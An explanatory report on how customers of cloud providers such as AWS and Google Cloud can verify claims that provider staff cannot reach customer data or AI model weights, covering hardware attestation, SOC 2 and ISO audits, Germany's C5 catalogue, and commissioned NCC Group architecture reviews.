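# How cloud customers can verify provider claims about staff access

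## What providers claim about staff access, and what would count as checking it

Cloud providers rent out computers that stay in the provider's buildings and are maintained by its staff. The largest general providers, often called hyperscalers, are Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Smaller firms, the GPU clouds, mainly rent out the accelerator chips that AI models run on. A provider's operators are the employees and contractors who have the privileges needed to keep these machines running, which ordinary users lack. Providers publish claims about what operators can access or do access. Customers can look for support for these claims in audit reports, outside reviews, signed statements from hardware, public software logs and contract rights. These sources differ a good deal in what they can establish.

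Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a customer with a lot at stake. In May 2026 it agreed to rent capacity in Colossus and Colossus II, two computing sites owned by SpaceX, which also develops AI models. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's share prospectus, which gives the price as $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. By November, IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) put the possible total at $120.5 billion, based on Anthropic's filings. Euronews (2026) reported that the first deal covered more than 220,000 Nvidia GPUs and was to benefit subscribers to Claude's paid plans. Serving those subscribers from SpaceX's machines requires loading Claude's weights, the numbers that training produces, onto the machines. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, and RAND, an American research institute, warned in 2024 that a thief would gain an almost unrestrained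 ability to abuse it.

Encrypting the weights on disk and on the network does not protect them while they are in use, because the chips have to compute with them. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models privately, explains that inference (using a trained model to produce an answer) needs direct access to the actual values. Homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on data without decrypting it, was not yet practical at that scale. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) accordingly treats protection of data in use as a further layer on top of storage and network encryption. Without that layer, prompts, generated text and weights all sit unencrypted in the server's memory and on the links between chips, according to Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). The AI developer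 Cohere also tells customers in its *Security Model* that an infrastructure provider can read anything in host memory unless special hardware prevents it. Asad and Grunseid's employer and Cohere both sell this protection, but the point about memory follows from how processors work. Providers differ in whether their staff have a way to get at that memory.

### How operators could reach the weights

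There are at least seven routes, and a provider can close one while leaving another open.

- An operator logs in to the physical server as an administrator. That puts the operator underneath the customer's virtual machine, at the level of the hypervisor (the software that divides one server among several virtual machines), where its memory is readable.
- Staff use administrative interfaces. Even if nobody can log in to the server, somebody needs commands to stop, copy and reconfigure machines. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that these commands can extend to duplicating a service or changing its security policy, and a thief may need nothing more.
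- The provider installs new software or firmware, the low-level code inside chips. Some providers also place helper programs inside customers' virtual machines. Anyone who can push an update to any of these can add a function that copies memory out.
- Weights sit in storage before they load, and in backups afterwards. Encryption helps only while the operator who can reach the disk cannot also reach the key.
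- Support tools such as debuggers and memory dumps exist to show engineers the inside of a failing machine. A full memory dump from a machine that is serving a model can include the weights.
- Most servers contain a management controller, a small separate computer through which staff can switch the server on, open a console or replace firmware from a distance. It works below the customer's operating system, so the customer's own logs would normally miss it.
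- Somebody in the building touches the hardware. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in GPU memory, points out that an attacker with access to the hardware or its network need not subvert any trusted software at all.

### Forbidden, limited or impossible

A provider can claim that it forbids staff to look at customer data, that few staff can look and it records what they do, or that no technical means of looking exists. AWS makes all three claims about different parts of its business, mostly on one page, *Operator Access on AWS*.

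The prohibition is the broadest of these claims. AWS says that it designs all its systems to prevent staff from accessing customer data for unauthorised purposes, and that its customer agreement and service terms include this commitment. Its privacy page more precisely prohibits remote access by staff for any purpose, including maintenance, unless the customer requests it or it is necessary to prevent fraud and abuse or to comply with the law. These exceptions suggest that staff could access at least some services when an exception applies. The same page has a table of more than a hundred services with a column headed "No remote access". Every service has a tick, subject to the same exceptions, so the column doesn't show whether staff are unable to access a service or only forbidden to.

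The second claim is that staff access is limited and recorded. AWS says on the operator-access page that employees can access only the systems a task requires, and only for as long as they need them. It says it logs any access to systems that hold customer data and traces each action to a named person, with no shared accounts. Sensitive operations need approval from more than one person. One team runs the access controls and another runs the monitoring, and an alarm goes off if the logging program on a server stops. AWS also says that staff sometimes have to enter internal resources that may hold customer data, for instance to fix a fault, and that an additional layer of control applies when they do.

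For some services AWS goes further and claims "zero operator access". The page names five:

- AWS Key Management Service, which looks after encryption keys
- Amazon EC2, the rented virtual servers, by way of a design called the Nitro System
- AWS Lambda, which runs short programs on demand
- Amazon EKS, which manages software containers
- AWS Wickr, an encrypted messaging service

According to AWS, the services listed on its operator-access page give its operators no technical means of reaching customer data, and the design guards even against coerced disclosure. The page introduces the list with "including", so other services may qualify, but a customer cannot assume that they do. The list omits Amazon S3, the storage service where a developer might well keep model weights before loading them. For S3, AWS instead promises that customers can encrypt their data so that AWS cannot use the keys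 without their authorisation. AWS also claims zero operator access for Mantle, a newer inference engine for Bedrock, its service for running AI models, but it makes that claim elsewhere, and the operator-access page does not mention Mantle. Customers who want the strongest claim therefore have to look for it service by service.

For a developer with model weights on rented servers, EC2 matters most. AWS says that all EC2 instances launched since early 2018 run on its Nitro System, which consists of AWS-designed cards that control the server, a security chip that protects its firmware, and a minimal hypervisor. In the design document, AWS says that no person or system can log in to a Nitro host, read an instance's memory or read its encrypted storage. It says that maintenance goes through a small set of logged commands, none of which exposes customer data. AWS acknowledges that its engineers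 therefore cannot debug certain rare faults in place, and have to reproduce them with the customer on separate test hardware. This is slight evidence for the claim, since customers who hit such a fault might notice if AWS engineers fixed it in place. The claim does not cover the customer's own administrators, whom AWS also calls operators. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* leaves customers to shut them out.

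AWS offers weaker assurances about physical access. On its operator-access page, it says that visits to a data centre require a time-limited request naming the part of the building, and that storage media leave only after being destroyed or wiped. It also says that its systems support always-on encryption of memory. The rules about visits and media limit what people may do, much like the rules AWS applies to services outside the zero-access list.

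Each kind of claim needs its own evidence. A claim that staff obey a rule can be checked against records of what they did. A claim that access is limited can be false even when everyone behaves well, for example if too many people hold a privilege, so a checker also has to look at who holds which privileges. A claim that staff have no means of access is about the machine. One working route refutes it, while supporting it requires checking every route, and a software update could still open a new one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic concede that outsiders can find limits on operator access difficult to verify, and for Nitro they rely on a third party's review.

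### One dishonest employee, or the whole company

Most of the controls AWS describes depend on some staff staying honest. A second approver stops a technician who acts alone, and a separate monitoring team can catch the technician afterwards. AWS makes the stronger claim that no individual or group could subvert its important controls, but the approvers and the monitoring team ultimately answer to the same management, which can change those controls. The Nitro security chip has the same limit. AWS says the chip protects servers from *unauthorised* changes to firmware, so this protection doesn't cover changes that AWS itself decides to make.

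A provider might act against a customer because a court or government orders it to, or because the customer is a competitor. According to Fortune (2026), Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the company "reserves the right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. That would mean cutting Anthropic off, which is different from reading its weights. But a company's leaders make this kind of decision, and rules for technicians would not prevent it.

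Researchers often leave out the case of a provider that breaks the agreed procedure. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), which proposes a way of hiding prompts from a cloud provider, assumes an "honest-but-curious" provider, one that follows the procedure but studies whatever it happens to see. The method offers no defence against a provider that doesn't follow the procedure. The assumption is justified partly on the grounds that providers have financial and reputational reasons to comply. This is sensible for a hyperscaler that depends on the trust of very many customers, and probably right most of the time. But a provider's reputation suffers only if somebody discovers the misconduct, and a customer may never learn that its weights were copied, because the original stays in place. The argument from reputation therefore presupposes some means of detection.

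Specialised hardware can let customers check some claims about staff access without relying only on the provider. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that keeps code and data isolated from the rest of the machine, including the hypervisor. As software loads into the TEE, the hardware computes a cryptographic hash called a measurement, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. The hardware signs the measurement so that a distant customer can check it, which is called remote attestation. These checks depend on a root of trust, the key or component that the rest of the chain assumes is trustworthy. In the Intel and NVIDIA systems that Asad and Grunseid tested, the chain leads back to the chip manufacturer, which is independent of the cloud provider. AWS designed the security hardware in Nitro itself, so customers there still depend on the provider for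 the root of trust.

Lost speed is no longer much of a reason to run models without a TEE. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of about 1–3% of inference throughput on well-configured NVIDIA B200 GPUs, although poor configurations lost 30–40% and training on eight GPUs lost 10–13%. They assumed that the protection works, but sources disagree about whether it keeps data encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid write that weights stay encrypted there. According to *CloakLM*, someone with physical access can still recover them from that memory unencrypted, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe the data as unencrypted inside the accelerator. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* says only that infrastructure staff should not be able to see weights "through normal platform control", which would hardly include attaching a probe to a circuit board.

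### Four questions to ask of any evidence

The same questions apply to an auditor's report, a hardware signature and a page on a provider's website.

1. Who observed it? It may have been the provider, a firm that the provider pays, a piece of hardware, or the customer. AWS's operator-access page is AWS describing AWS.
2. Did they see the design or the running system? A reviewer who reads design documents can find that a system has no login function on paper. Whether the server that holds the weights today matches the documents is a separate matter.
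3. What period and which machines does it cover? Providers change their software constantly and run many kinds of server. A finding about one service in one year may not carry over to the next year, or to the service next to it.
4. Who could have falsified it? The answer should cover both the lone employee and the company, because evidence that no technician could forge may be easy for the employer to forge.

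AWS says that its support staff have no access to customer data, that they work through dedicated roles which each customer can disable, and that any use of those roles appears in CloudTrail, an activity log that customers can read. AWS's software generates the log entries. They concern the running system, and new ones are added for as long as the customer keeps the log. They cover the support roles in that customer's account but not, for example, activity at the management controller. A support engineer probably could not suppress an entry, but AWS could, because it writes and runs the logging software.

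## SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates

Large providers pay an accounting firm to examine their controls, meaning the procedures and technical measures that restrict what staff can do. This gives customers evidence beyond records such as CloudTrail, which the provider writes itself. The accountants see internal records that customers don't, such as who asked for access to a live server and who approved it. They usually produce a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the main US professional body for accountants, sets the rules for SOC reports, which date from 2011 according to Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*.

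### How a SOC 2 report comes about

The provider's management first writes a description of the system and signs a statement that its controls worked. AWS's *System and Organization Controls 3 (SOC 3) Report* (2024), a public document covering the year to September 2024, shows that AWS's managers also set the boundaries of the system, identified the commitments to customers and the risks to those commitments, designed the controls, and selected the categories of criteria for the examination.

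The auditors judge the description by one set of AICPA criteria and the controls by another, according to a statement on the US Department of Labor's website (2022). The criteria for controls are in AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020). AWS's 2024 report covers all five categories in that title except processing integrity.

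Operator access falls mostly under the CC6 security criteria, which cover logical access (through software) and physical access. CC6.2 requires a company to authorise users before giving them credentials, and to remove the credentials once the authorisation ends. CLA's *New SOC 2 Report Framework Addresses Emerging Risks* reproduces the wording. CC6.3 covers how much access each role gets, including the principle that people should have no more than their job requires. CC6.4 covers entry to data centres, CC6.5 the disposal of equipment that has held data, and CC6.8 unauthorised software.

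These criteria are general because they have to suit a payroll firm as well as a cloud provider. The AICPA adds "points of focus", which suggest what to consider under each criterion. According to EY's *AICPA revises guidance on applying its Trust Services Criteria and SOC 2* (2022), the 2022 revision encourages companies to consider the accounts of contractors, vendors and automated services, as well as those of employees. This matters for rented servers, which contractors may maintain. But CLA notes that nobody has to assess whether a company has addressed every point of focus.

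Management also chooses how to meet each criterion. For CC6.2, it might adopt a rule that a manager approves each request for access to live servers and that a program deletes the access when an employee leaves. The auditors decide whether the rule is good enough for the criterion, then test whether staff followed it. They can interview people, watch them work, inspect records or carry out the control again themselves. They record any failure as an exception. They then give an opinion on whether the controls provided reasonable assurance that the company met its commitments. They can give a clean ("unqualified") opinion despite some exceptions, for example if another control made up for the failure. A qualified opinion means they found a material problem in some part of the system.

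An auditor's opinion is only as strong as the commitments it covers. In the 2024 report, AWS commits to designs that "appropriately restrict unauthorized internal and external access to data". On its operator-access page, AWS makes the much stronger claim that for some services no technical means of access exists. An auditor could give a clean opinion on the first statement without establishing the second.

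Management's description in the 2024 report includes some claims of the stronger kind. For its key management service, AWS writes that employees have no tools to retrieve keys from the hardware modules that hold them, and that changing the modules' software takes more than one person. To find out whether and how the auditors tested these claims, a customer needs the confidential SOC 2 report, because a SOC 3 report leaves out the individual tests.

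### SOC 1, 2 and 3, and the two types

A SOC 1 report covers controls that affect customers' financial accounts, so it is of little use to a developer worried about model weights. SOC 2 is the detailed security report, and SOC 3 is a public summary of it that includes the auditor's opinion. AWS's customer page *SOC* says that AWS requires a non-disclosure agreement before anyone can read its SOC 1 or SOC 2 reports. Customers therefore can't publish the exceptions they find or easily discuss them with each other.

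SOC 2 reports come in two types. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, auditors also test how the controls worked over a period, often a year. Google Cloud's *SOC 2* describes the same distinction, and Google issues only Type 2 reports.

A Type 1 report is mostly useful for a new service that has no records to sample yet. AWS opened its European Sovereign Cloud, which is separate from its other regions, in January 2026. AWS describes the SOC 2 report for it as covering the "design and implementation" of controls, including one on operation by staff resident in the EU. This sounds like a Type 1 report, which would support the claim that AWS has set up such an arrangement but give little evidence of whether AWS kept to it for a year.

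### Reading a report for operator access

A developer that keeps weights in AWS storage and runs them on EC2 servers should start with the list of services in scope. According to AWS's *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (2026), the reports cover 188 services from April 2025 to March 2026. EC2, the S3 storage service and the AI service Bedrock were all in scope in 2024. But according to the AWS report, the foundation models offered through Bedrock "are not included in the design of the controls". A developer whose own model is on Bedrock should ask what that exclusion means for its weights.

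Google's list can mislead customers in a similar way. The core report covers Compute Engine, its rented virtual machines, but Bare Metal Solution, which provides whole physical servers without Google's hypervisor, has its own report. Google Cloud issues the core report every quarter and the separate ones once or twice a year. The core list also includes Access Transparency, which gives customers logs of what Google's administrators do with their content. This provides some assurance because it puts the logging service under Google's audited controls, but a customer would have to read the tests in the report to learn whether anyone checked that the logs are complete.

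A provider that relies on a subcontractor can include that company's controls in its audit or "carve out" the company. In a carve-out, the report names the subcontractor and lists the controls expected of it, but the auditors don't test those controls. If a GPU cloud rents space from a data-centre firm and carves that firm out, the GPU cloud's report includes no tests of who can enter the building. The customer also needs the data-centre firm's report for the same site and period. For example, Salesforce, which runs software on AWS, passes AWS's report on to its own customers. According to Salesforce's *SOC 2 Report* page, those customers are bound by AWS's confidentiality terms.

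The report also lists controls that customers are responsible for, such as restricting their own administrators or managing their encryption keys, and the auditors assume that customers have these in place. A developer that never turned on encryption for its stored weights therefore cannot rely on findings that depend on that encryption.

The exceptions are probably the most informative part of a SOC 2 report. For operator access, the relevant ones are accounts that stayed active after a job ended, approvals given after the access, and log reviews that nobody did. *SOC Reports* (2026), from AAFCPAs, an accounting firm that reads many such reports, warns that a report with no exceptions can raise concern because most organisations have some.

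Every report is out of date when it arrives. AWS's SOC 2 periods end in March and September, and AWS usually publishes nine or ten weeks later, so in mid-November the newest tested evidence is more than seven months old. Google's quarterly cycle limits the gap to about five months. Both companies cover the gap with bridge letters, which they update monthly. Google Cloud explains that in a bridge letter, the provider's management summarises material changes or problems since the period ended. No auditor tests the contents, so customers must rely on the provider's word for the most recent months.

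### What a sample can find

Auditors rarely check every access grant. If staff break the approval rule in 1% of grants and an auditor checks 25 at random, the probability that all 25 are in order is 0.99^25, or about 78%. The auditor therefore has about a 22% chance of finding at least one violation. If staff break the rule in 5% of grants, the chance of finding one rises to about 72%.

The sample size of 25 is only an example. The table gives the chance of finding at least one violation for other sample sizes, assuming a very large number of grants.

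| Share of grants that break the rule | 25 checked | 60 checked | 300 checked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 6% | 26% |
| 1% | 22% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 72% | 95% | over 99.9% |

Finding no violations in a sample of 25 is weak evidence that violations are rare. If staff broke the rule 11% of the time, about one in 20 samples of that size would still show no violations. Auditors also run other tests, and a provider with violations that frequent would probably fail one of them. Where software enforces the rule, checking a single case can be reasonable if the auditors also check who can change the software. The Journal of Accountancy's article on "fast and easy" reports advises companies to ask an audit firm about its sampling before hiring it. Customers can look for the sample sizes in the report's section on tests, or ask for them.

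The calculation also assumes that the auditor samples from a complete list. The provider's systems generate the list, and someone who gets into a server through its management controller with a shared password may never appear on it. Careful auditors compare the accounts on the servers with the approvals on file, which catches some of these cases, but sampling is still much better at detecting carelessness than deliberate concealment.

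Auditors test whether staff followed the control, so even a check of every grant would not show whether anyone read a customer's data. An engineer might get approval to repair a failing server, take a memory dump that includes a customer's weights, and keep a copy. The grant would still pass the test because the approval was in order. Conversely, a former employee's account that stays open for a week counts as an exception even if nobody uses it. A good Type 2 report is therefore decent evidence that a provider limits and records access, but fairly poor evidence that nobody read customers' data.

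When a provider suspects that someone has looked at customer data, it investigates this itself. AWS writes in its 2024 report that its security engineers identify improper access "to the extent possible". Its security leadership and lawyers then decide whether the law or a contract requires AWS to tell the customer.

### ISO certificates and Germany's C5

Providers often display ISO certificates next to their SOC 2 reports. ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. It covers how an organisation assesses its risks, chooses measures against them and maintains those measures. A certification body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, normally valid for three years, with a lighter audit in each of the years between.

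The certificate names the organisation and the scope but includes no test results or exceptions. The Statement of Applicability is more useful. In it, the organisation marks which of the standard's 93 reference controls it applies and justifies leaving out the rest. A customer can see whether the provider has adopted, for instance, the control on privileged access rights, but not how the provider implemented it or how often staff ignored it. Even a good Statement of Applicability therefore contains less information about operator access than a SOC 2 Type 2 report.

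ISO 27017 adds controls for cloud services to those of ISO 27001, including keeping customers' virtual environments apart, according to the website Cyber Compliance Watch. ISO 27018 covers personal data in public clouds, and has rules on using the data only as the customer instructs and on telling the customer about legal demands for it. The standard applies to prompts that contain personal data, as they often do. Model weights generally don't contain any, so a developer shouldn't read an ISO 27018 certificate as a promise about them.

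Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has a more demanding scheme, the Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5). The BSI first published it in 2016, according to its page on the catalogue. Independent auditors examine a provider against the criteria and write a Type 1 or Type 2 report, much as with SOC 2. The main difference is that a government agency wrote the C5 criteria specifically for clouds, which leaves the provider less room to choose what the audit covers.

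C5 addresses operator access much more directly than any of the CC6 criteria in SOC 2. Criterion IDM-07 of its 2020 edition requires the provider to inform customers when its internal or external staff read or write their unencrypted data without prior consent. The notice must give the cause, time, duration, type and scope of the access. Contracts can exclude this notice, so customers should check theirs. An auditor who tests IDM-07 examines how the provider handled actual instances of access, but only those the provider detected.

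The BSI published the current version, C5:2026, on 7 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026* (2026), which describes it as non-binding. Other German rules can still make a C5 report compulsory, and heise online's *BSI criteria catalog for cloud computing C5 requires more* calls the requirements a legal precondition for many service providers. The new edition has 168 criteria in 17 domains. The additions include criteria on customer separation and on confidential computing, which uses trusted execution environments to protect data while chips process it. A C5:2026 audit could therefore cover some of the hardware protections that a SOC 2 auditor examines only if management included them in its controls.

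Customers will probably see reports under the old edition of C5 for a while. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Federal Office for Information Security adopted Cloud Computing Compliance Criteria Catalogue (C5):2026*, the new criteria apply to audits that begin on or after 1 June 2027. KPMG's *Minimum requirements for security of cloud services* instead ties the change to assessment periods from that date. An audit that begins in July 2027 and looks back over the previous year would therefore fall under the new criteria according to the first source, but not the second. Providers can already use the new edition, so a customer reading a report in December 2026 has to check which edition it cites.

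### The provider hires the auditor

The obvious objection to all of these documents is that the provider chooses and pays the auditor. For a SOC 2 report, the provider also sets the boundary of the system being audited and defines the controls. Ernst & Young audits AWS and, together with Coalfire, Google Cloud. An auditor that displeases a client this large could lose a lot of work. Customers who rely on the report have no say in choosing the auditor and usually have no contract with it.

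Accountants say professional standards bind them even when the provider pays for the audit. An auditor has to be independent of the client. *SOC engagements*, an ethics article in the Journal of Accountancy, says that any arrangement limiting the auditor's ability to set the scope and timing, get evidence or report deficiencies can threaten that independence. The provider can define its controls, but the auditor can find that they don't meet the SOC 2 criteria. Accountants who ignore the standards risk a complaint to the state board that licenses them.

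Accounting firms also inspect each other. According to Secureframe, which sells compliance software, about every three years another firm examines some of a firm's engagements and gives it one of three ratings, from pass to fail. The AICPA classes SOC 2 engagements as "must select", so a review of a firm that does this work has to include them. The reviewer examines the working papers behind the report.

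In 2026 the AICPA conceded that this hadn't been enough. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes an alert that the AICPA sent to reviewers in May. One risk was that some firms were using the same risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different clients, which breaks professional standards. The AICPA told reviewers that one SOC 2 file is often not enough to reveal this, and that they should compare several, often about five, where the risk looks high. From June its staff planned to contact the leaders of upcoming reviews early, and experts re-examine some of the reviewers' work. According to Bright Defense's *AICPA Advances 2026 Attestation Changes for SOC 2*, the AICPA has also proposed changes to the underlying attestation standards, in drafts from February and March 2026.

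Peer review is a fairly good safeguard against Ernst & Young inventing tests for a hyperscaler, because the firm would also have to falsify its working papers and would risk losing far more than one client's fees. It does much less about a narrow scope. A provider that leaves a service out of its report, or commits only to "appropriate" restrictions, has broken no rule that a peer reviewer would enforce. Peer reviewers also work from the auditor's files and don't go back to the provider's servers to check whether the evidence in those files was true.

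### The allegations against Delve

Smaller companies often get their SOC 2 reports with help from firms that sell compliance software. In 2026, *Delve*, an anonymous Substack post by DeepDelver, accused one of these firms, the startup Delve, of producing fake evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms then signed. Corporate Compliance Insights reported that the accusers, drawing on a leaked spreadsheet, had examined 494 SOC 2 reports and found 493 nearly identical. The accusations also cover evidence for ISO 27001 certificates, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026).

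Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that Delve denies the accusations, saying that independent auditors issue the opinions and that the similarities come from standard industry templates. Some similarity is normal, since many startups run similar software and face the same criteria. But templates would not explain the other main allegation, that Delve gave customers evidence of board meetings and tests that never happened. Several clients, including the software companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, announced they were moving to rivals. The startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve, which it had backed, from its directory, according to The Tech (2026), the student newspaper at MIT. Neither step proves fraud, and in May, Fortune's *Greenboard raises $15.5 million Series A* (2026) was still referring to allegations.

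There is stronger evidence for a wider problem of careless reports than for the accusations against Delve. Accountants were complaining about the problem in the Journal of Accountancy in February, before those accusations appeared. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said that any five reports from some high-volume firms would be identical except for the client's logo. Schellman competes with cheaper firms and so has a reason to criticize them, but the AICPA's instructions to reviewers address the same fault.

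The Delve accusations matter more to developers considering a small GPU cloud, whose auditor they may not recognize, than to customers of AWS or Google Cloud. The accusations don't concern Ernst & Young's reports on those two providers. AAFCPAs recommends checking an unfamiliar auditor's peer-review history and professional standing. Developers can also compare the report's system description with what they know of the service. If a GPU cloud's description leaves out GPUs or who can reach the servers' management controllers, the audit probably didn't cover them.

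## Architecture reviews that providers commission

The accountants who write SOC 2 reports mostly test whether staff followed rules. AWS and Google have hired security consultants to support the engineering claim that staff have no technical means of access. NCC Group, a British cybersecurity firm, has published at least five of these reviews, one for AWS and four for Google. In a pure architecture review, the consultants judge a system's design from documents and interviews. In some of the Google reviews they also read source code or probed running machines.

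### The review of AWS Nitro

AWS engaged NCC in the last quarter of 2022 to review the Nitro System, the platform under its EC2 servers, according to *Public Report* (Redford, 2023), the page where NCC released the result in May 2023. *Affirmations sur les API et la sécurité d'AWS Nitro System* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the French edition of the full report, assesses seven claims that AWS makes about its hosts, the physical servers beneath customers' virtual machines. Several of these claims concern the administrative APIs, the fixed set of commands operators use to manage a host.

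1. AWS employees have no way to log in to a host.
2. No administrative API can reach customer content on a host.
3. Employees have no way to read customer content on a host's own storage or on encrypted EBS volumes (EBS is AWS's network disk service).
4. Employees have no way to read encrypted data as it crosses the network.
5. The administrative APIs always check who is asking and whether that person has permission.
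6. The system always logs use of those APIs.
7. Hosts run only tested and signed software from an authorised deployment service, and no employee can put code on them directly.

The consultants interviewed several experienced Nitro engineers, including the lead engineer, and AWS showed them further material by screen sharing. They read internal design documents on an AWS system and made no copies. The discussions and analysis took several weeks, and planning and further review were spread over several months.

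Redford and Kuan concluded that the architecture fully supports all seven claims. They found that the host software has no function for running arbitrary commands, no way to enable one, and no emergency procedure for bypassing the restrictions. No API moves customer content to a place where an operator could read it. Each API request must carry a short-lived token that ties it to a particular operator and particular resources, and quotas limit how many resources that operator can affect in a given period. A malicious operator could therefore do about as much damage as a small hardware failure. AWS monitors the logs for odd patterns, and its internal attack team tests whether staff respond to them. The storage claim does not cover unencrypted EBS volumes, which customers can still choose, so it gives no assurance to a developer who leaves weights on one.

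The review is good evidence that AWS designed Nitro to keep its staff out. Faking it would have required several senior engineers to describe a system that does not exist and answer weeks of questions about it without contradicting each other.

NCC's review is much weaker evidence about the servers themselves. NCC did no hands-on testing and did not look closely at how AWS had built any component. The scope excluded the Nitro hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and the software on them, the wider EC2 control services, and physical security. Redford and Kuan write that they cannot attest that what AWS told them is accurate or that the implementation matches the design.

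For a developer with model weights in memory, the omission of the hypervisor is probably the most serious of these gaps. None of the seven claims mentions memory by name. Weights in memory are safe from operators if nobody can log in, no command reads memory, and nobody can install software that does. But the hypervisor allocates that memory, and a flaw or hidden function in it could expose the weights even if all three conditions hold. Trail of Bits, another security firm, faced the same limit when it examined Nitro Enclaves, which are isolated compartments that customers can create inside an EC2 instance. Its *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024) treats the hypervisor as something users have to assume is correct and not malicious.

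The review also barely addresses what AWS could do as a company. The signing requirement restricts an employee who wants to load private code onto a host, but AWS could authorise and sign a version that copies memory, and the claim about signed software would still be true. Redford and Kuan give no assurance about later changes to the system or to policy, whether voluntary or compelled. They argue that AWS's commercial interests favour staff having no access, but a court order would override those interests.

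### How AWS describes the result

*AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities*, by AWS vice-president Anthony Liguori, presented the review to customers. Liguori lists the seven claims accurately and quotes NCC's conclusion with its qualifier, "as a matter of design". He leaves out the exclusions and sends readers to the report for scope and method. He also writes that the report validates the claims for AWS's production hosts, but NCC validated an architecture and declined to vouch for what AWS had built from it.

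AWS's wording later became broader. When AWS introduced the report in Global Security Mag's *Delivering on the AWS Digital Sovereignty Pledge*, its statement still included the words "by design". In the conference talk *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, Wilson (2026) showed a slide that described claims without assurance as "veneer security" and said that NCC had "affirmed all Nitro System security claims". But AWS's security claims include one that the Nitro security chip prevents unauthorised changes to firmware, which was outside NCC's scope.

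### Four reviews for Google

Google gave NCC more material to examine for some reviews. Two of these concern Confidential Space, a Google Cloud service for analysing data that several organisations want to keep from each other. A program that they have all approved runs in a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the processor encrypts, and whoever starts the program sees only the result. For *Confidential Space Security Review*, Gazdag, Brooks and Chlopecki (2022) had source code for several components, tested a preview version over about two months, and found no vulnerabilities.

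That result is less relevant to staff access than it seems, because the "operator" whom Gazdag and colleagues wanted to keep out was the customer who starts the program. Google's staff are involved only indirectly, because Google certifies the key that signs the machine's measurements and maintains the database of values used to check them.

Pey, Gazdag and Costa (2025), in *Confidential Space Security Assessment*, considered insiders at the cloud provider. By then Google had added support for TDX, Intel's trusted execution environment for virtual machines, and for Intel Trust Authority, an Intel service that can check a machine's measurements in place of Google's own checker. Most of the assessment was testing on running machines. The report's summary describes the test environment as production with some pre-production features, but its engagement data list the environment as pre-production.

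The testing found a fault that a design review could easily miss. The machines included AppArmor, a Linux security feature that restricts what each program may do, and the startup logs listed it as enabled. But the folder that should have held its rules was empty, so it restricted nothing. Someone who read the configuration and the logs without checking the folder would have concluded that the feature was working. Pey and colleagues rated the possible impact as medium, but the exploitability and the overall risk as low.

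Their threat analysis deals more with operators. Intel's service compares a machine's measurements with reference values that Google supplies and signs. An insider who altered these values could get the service to approve a machine with altered firmware, which could then leak the data. Pey and colleagues list signature checks and an audit trail as the existing protections, and suggest that Google require several people to approve any change. Signature checks stop intruders who lack the signing key, but not Google itself. In their summary, Pey and colleagues write that the Intel and AWS integrations remove the need for implicit trust in Google, which looks too strong given the threats they list.

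Visinescu (2024), in *Confidential Mode for Hyperdisk*, examined a much narrower question. Hyperdisk is Google's network disk storage, and in confidential mode only secure hardware should hold the unencrypted key to a disk. Visinescu read internal documents and confirmed that the design keeps the unencrypted key out of the shared infrastructure and prevents anyone from extracting it from the secure hardware. Google had some details left out of the public report to protect its intellectual property. The conclusion also depends on AMD's processors not leaking secrets. NCC had examined those processors separately in 2023, with access to code and nine times the effort.

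As Visinescu describes it, Google's storage software sends data to the secure hardware for encryption, and gets decrypted data back to pass to the customer's machine. Someone in control of that software might be able to read the data as it passes through, without ever seeing the key. The two properties that Visinescu checked do not rule this out, yet the report assures users that only they can access their data.

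The largest review concerns Private AI Compute, which runs AI features for mobile devices on Google's servers. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) describes an architecture review in April and May, followed by a closer examination of selected components until September. *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues, 2025) reports eleven issues, none rated high or critical. One of the more serious was that someone at Google might link a prompt to its sender by comparing request times.

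Even in this review, the consultants often depended on Google's staff and tools. They lacked the permissions to check for themselves whether a crashing program would save users' data in a memory dump, so Google showed them over a shared screen that three programs produced no dump when deliberately crashed. According to Google's documentation, only these three programs handle raw user data, but NCC could not feasibly confirm this. Anderson and colleagues recommended testing the running system to see whether the controls work as designed.

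| Review | Effort | What NCC worked from | Findings | Main exclusions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AWS Nitro, 2023: Redford and Kuan | Several weeks, plus planning and review over several months | Interviews and documents | No design gaps | Hypervisor, firmware, Nitro cards, EC2 control services, physical security |
| Confidential Space, 2022: Gazdag and colleagues | 68 person-days, three consultants | Documents, source code and tests of a preview version | No vulnerabilities | Physical attacks on the processor, side channels, collusion by the program's author |
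| Confidential Mode for Hyperdisk, 2024: Visinescu | 10 person-days | Documents only | No issues | Source code, communication between components |
| Confidential Space, 2025: Pey and colleagues | 34 person-days, three consultants | Mostly tests of running machines, some source code | 7 low-risk and 5 informational issues | Intel TDX itself |
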